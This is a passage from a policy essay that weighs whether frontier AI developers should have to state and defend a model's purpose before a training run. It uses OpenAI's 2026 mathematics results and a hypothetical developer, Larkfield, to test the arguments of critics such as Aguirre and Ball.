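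If OpenAI had needed to file a purpose statement on August 27, it could easily have named mathematics. A year earlier, its general-purpose reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's February attempt at ten research-level problems with another model. In May, a general-purpose model disproved a geometry conjecture nearly 80 years old, and OpenAI called the progress "not unexpected". Ten more results followed in August.

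The amount was much harder to predict. OpenAI says the pace surprised its mathematicians. It also had no fixed plan to attempt Navier–Stokes. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company began that work after hearing rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two famous problems. A target of twenty open problems that looked ambitious in August might have looked far too low by October.

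A low estimate does no harm unless it leads to a refusal, and a rule need not penalize a developer whose model does better than promised. The objection is stronger over longer periods. According to Scientific American, AI systems failed "spectacularly" at Olympiad problems until 2025, so a developer writing a few years earlier would have had little reason to promise research mathematics. Opponents are probably right about benefits several models ahead, but a statement for one training run only has to look about a year ahead.

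Mathematics is also an unusually easy case. OpenAI had tested its models on it repeatedly, and a computer can check many of the proofs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that cancer research offers no such right-or-wrong feedback. A developer might find it much harder to state a credible target for cancer research.

An alternatives test on the same run would have been difficult. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the company's public Claude Fable model had reproduced about half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours. Alpöge works for a competitor, and nobody had yet published a fair side-by-side comparison. He and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had also worked on related fluid problems with existing models for almost a year, and had a breakthrough on August 15, before OpenAI's training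 run began. Existing models, sometimes with expert help, could already do part of the work, but they had not solved hundreds of open problems in a few weeks.

A reviewer might also have proposed a specialized model. Willison notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. But contest problems have known answers, and OpenAI's May result came from a model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics. A reviewer who insisted on a specialized model in August could easily have given up most of the results published in October.

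### Private gain and public need

Larkfield expects the new model to earn $6 billion. Suppose $5 billion of that would come from customers who would otherwise buy a nearly identical model from a rival. Those sales would benefit Larkfield's shareholders but do very little for the public, just as Toledo's cargo hub would have taken most of its jobs from Fort Wayne. Critics of the companies therefore say that expected revenue should not count as need.

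Companies can reply that customers pay only for things they want, and that sales are better evidence of value than a reviewer's opinion. That is a fair point about the remaining $1 billion, but revenue omits harm to people who are not customers, and it can also greatly understate value. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a customer would have paid about $2,000 for the tokens, or units of text, that its model needed to solve the ten August problems. If the results matter to mathematics at all, they are presumably worth much more than that.

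Some mathematicians doubt that they are a benefit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the field is divided between excitement and worry that AI will weaken human understanding and effort. A rule could leave such disputes open and require Larkfield to separate the benefits to users and the public from its own revenue, and to say how much of each an existing model already provides.

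### Whether reviewers know enough

Reviewers would need to understand both AI and the fields that might benefit from it, and many of the people who know most about AI work for AI companies. Mathematics again offers an encouraging comparison, because nine prominent mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, formed an unpaid group called AGMAI in September to advise AI companies on how to release results. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they chose to be independent.

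These mathematicians are better able than any government office to judge which proofs matter. But they have no power over the companies' decisions, and their first task was to advise on results that already existed. Predicting how much good a planned model will do is a different skill, which mathematicians may not have.

How much a reviewer has to know depends on the rule. To check whether Larkfield's model analyzes half of the data sets correctly, the reviewer needs a good test and someone to run it. To compare the model with two specialized ones, the reviewer needs forecasts of how models that nobody has trained would perform, and experts could reasonably disagree about those forecasts. To decide whether the country needs the model more than it needs nurses, the reviewer needs knowledge of the whole economy that perhaps nobody has.

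### Rivals abroad

A refusal in one country would not bind companies elsewhere. If Larkfield drops its run and a Chinese company trains a similar model, Americans still face many of the same risks and Larkfield loses the business. Aguirre accepts that a company can usually get around a local ban by moving, and so wants the United States and China to agree on limits. Aguirre thinks they could enforce these limits through the few companies that make advanced chips.

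This is a serious objection to refusing runs but a weak one to asking for a purpose. Writing measurable claims might take Larkfield a few weeks, which is unlikely to decide an international race. Refusing a run may still reduce risk even if one dangerous model already exists, because a second one adds its own accidents and misuse.

Competition could also weaken the rule. If "a rival will build it anyway" counts as a need, every frontier developer can claim it for every model, and the reviewer will never refuse a model. To prevent this, a legislature would have to exclude that answer or let a different official, such as one responsible for national security, decide whether it is true.

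### Who can afford the paperwork

Suppose the statement and its supporting tests cost Larkfield $500,000. That is 0.025 percent of the price of the run, too little to deter anyone. Skeptics conclude that a large company will simply hire people to write good statements, and they are right if nobody can refuse a run. But a reviewer with the power to refuse could reject Larkfield's run, however well written the statement, by pointing to two cheaper models that meet the same targets.

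Small companies have more reason to worry, because the same statement would cost a tenth of the budget for a $5 million run. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models later, including some from companies that cannot easily comply. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly or apply the rule only to companies that spend heavily on AI. Ball prefers to regulate companies rather than models, partly because developers update models almost weekly and nobody can say exactly when an old model becomes a new one.

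### Aguirre's case for bounded purposes

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in effect applies an alternatives test to the whole industry. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", systems built to stay under human control, can provide the cures, scientific discoveries and relief from dull work that supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) promise. In this view, the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. A tool can have one or two of these properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent general model is much safer if it only answers questions.

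To get there, Aguirre would cap the computing power behind any model's output, initially at 10^27 operations, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Licenses would depend on evidence that a system is safe and controllable. Larkfield's training run is below the cap, so the company could go ahead if it met the safety requirements for a model of that ability. The plan does not rely on purpose statements, so nobody would have to decide whether the public needed the model.

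OpenAI's mathematics results only partly support Aguirre. A highly capable general model produced them, and it is not clear that a narrower one could have. But *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Asking a question and waiting three hours for the answer is fairly close to using a tool. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to describe that way, because OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which took 88 hours to reach the solution.

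Aguirre's argument is therefore more persuasive about autonomy than about generality. It is also a prediction, since nobody has shown that tools alone could provide most of the benefits people expect from AGI. If curing a disease turned out to require years of independent experiments by AI, Aguirre's limits would delay the cure. Aguirre would accept that delay, and might allow more powerful systems later if people first learned to control them and decided together to build them.

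### The case for innovation without prior permission

The best argument against a purpose rule is that people discover what a technology is for by using it. Thousands of customers try a model on their own problems and keep the uses that work, and no applicant or reviewer could list those uses beforehand. If Larkfield needed a convincing case first, people would lose the uses that nobody could have defended in advance.

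Officials also have a reason to refuse too often. If they approve a harmful model, the public may blame them, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they refuse a model. Society also has other ways to deal with harm. Courts can make companies pay for it, and laws can forbid fraud or hacking regardless of the tool used.

Ball borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between rules that set a process and rules that pursue a goal, and wants AI governance to set a process. Ball compares this to a constitution, which sets out how to settle disputes but not what the country should achieve. A test of public need instead requires someone to choose a goal.

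The argument against permission works best when mistakes are small and reversible. Compensation is not much use after a catastrophe, and Ball agrees that societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new AI capabilities. Ball proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies would certify developers that met a higher standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse. The danger of catastrophe is a reason to test whether Larkfield's model is safe, but it does not by itself justify asking whether anyone needs the model. The argument is very strong against letting a reviewer decide what is needed, and much weaker against requiring Larkfield to say what it expects the model to improve and check afterward whether it did.

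### Making a statement bind

Requiring measurable claims would do the most to prevent boilerplate. Larkfield would have to state which tasks the model would improve on and by how much, and the reviewer would hold the test questions so that the company could not train on them. This would favor benefits that are easy to score. It might be impossible to put a number on explaining a lease more kindly or giving better advice to a grieving person. Someone would also have to pay for new tests as models became too capable for the old ones.

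A year after release, the reviewer could publish the model's results beside Larkfield's claims, and demand stronger evidence for the next run if the model had fallen well short. This comparison would discourage Larkfield from promising too much, and an alternatives test would discourage it from promising too little, because an existing model might meet a low target and make the run unnecessary. But the comparison may also lead companies to avoid ambitious runs whose results are hard to predict. Larkfield may also have updated the model dozens of times or replaced it by the time the comparison appears.

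The law needs a separate review trigger for purpose drift, because most use of a general model could soon fall outside its stated purposes. It might require a fresh review when an unlisted use exceeded a tenth of all use, or when customers began leaving the model to work for days without supervision. Larkfield would then have to classify its customers' conversations, which is bad for their privacy, and it could not do so if it published the weights for others to run. Unexpected beneficial uses would also trigger reviews. OpenAI might have had to return to the reviewer in September if its statement had not named mathematics. Letting a new use continue during the review, unless it raised a specific danger, would reduce the delay but would also allow some harm before anyone had examined the use.

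Finally, the law could limit the reviewer to a closed list of questions. Larkfield would say which tasks the model should improve, by how much and for whom, which alternatives it had tested, and why each fell short. The reviewer could not refuse the run over jobs or electricity, or quietly add new aims as Norway's regulator did. But a reviewer who noticed a new danger would have to wait for the legislature to add a question, and a translator who feared losing work to Larkfield's model would also have to complain to the legislature.
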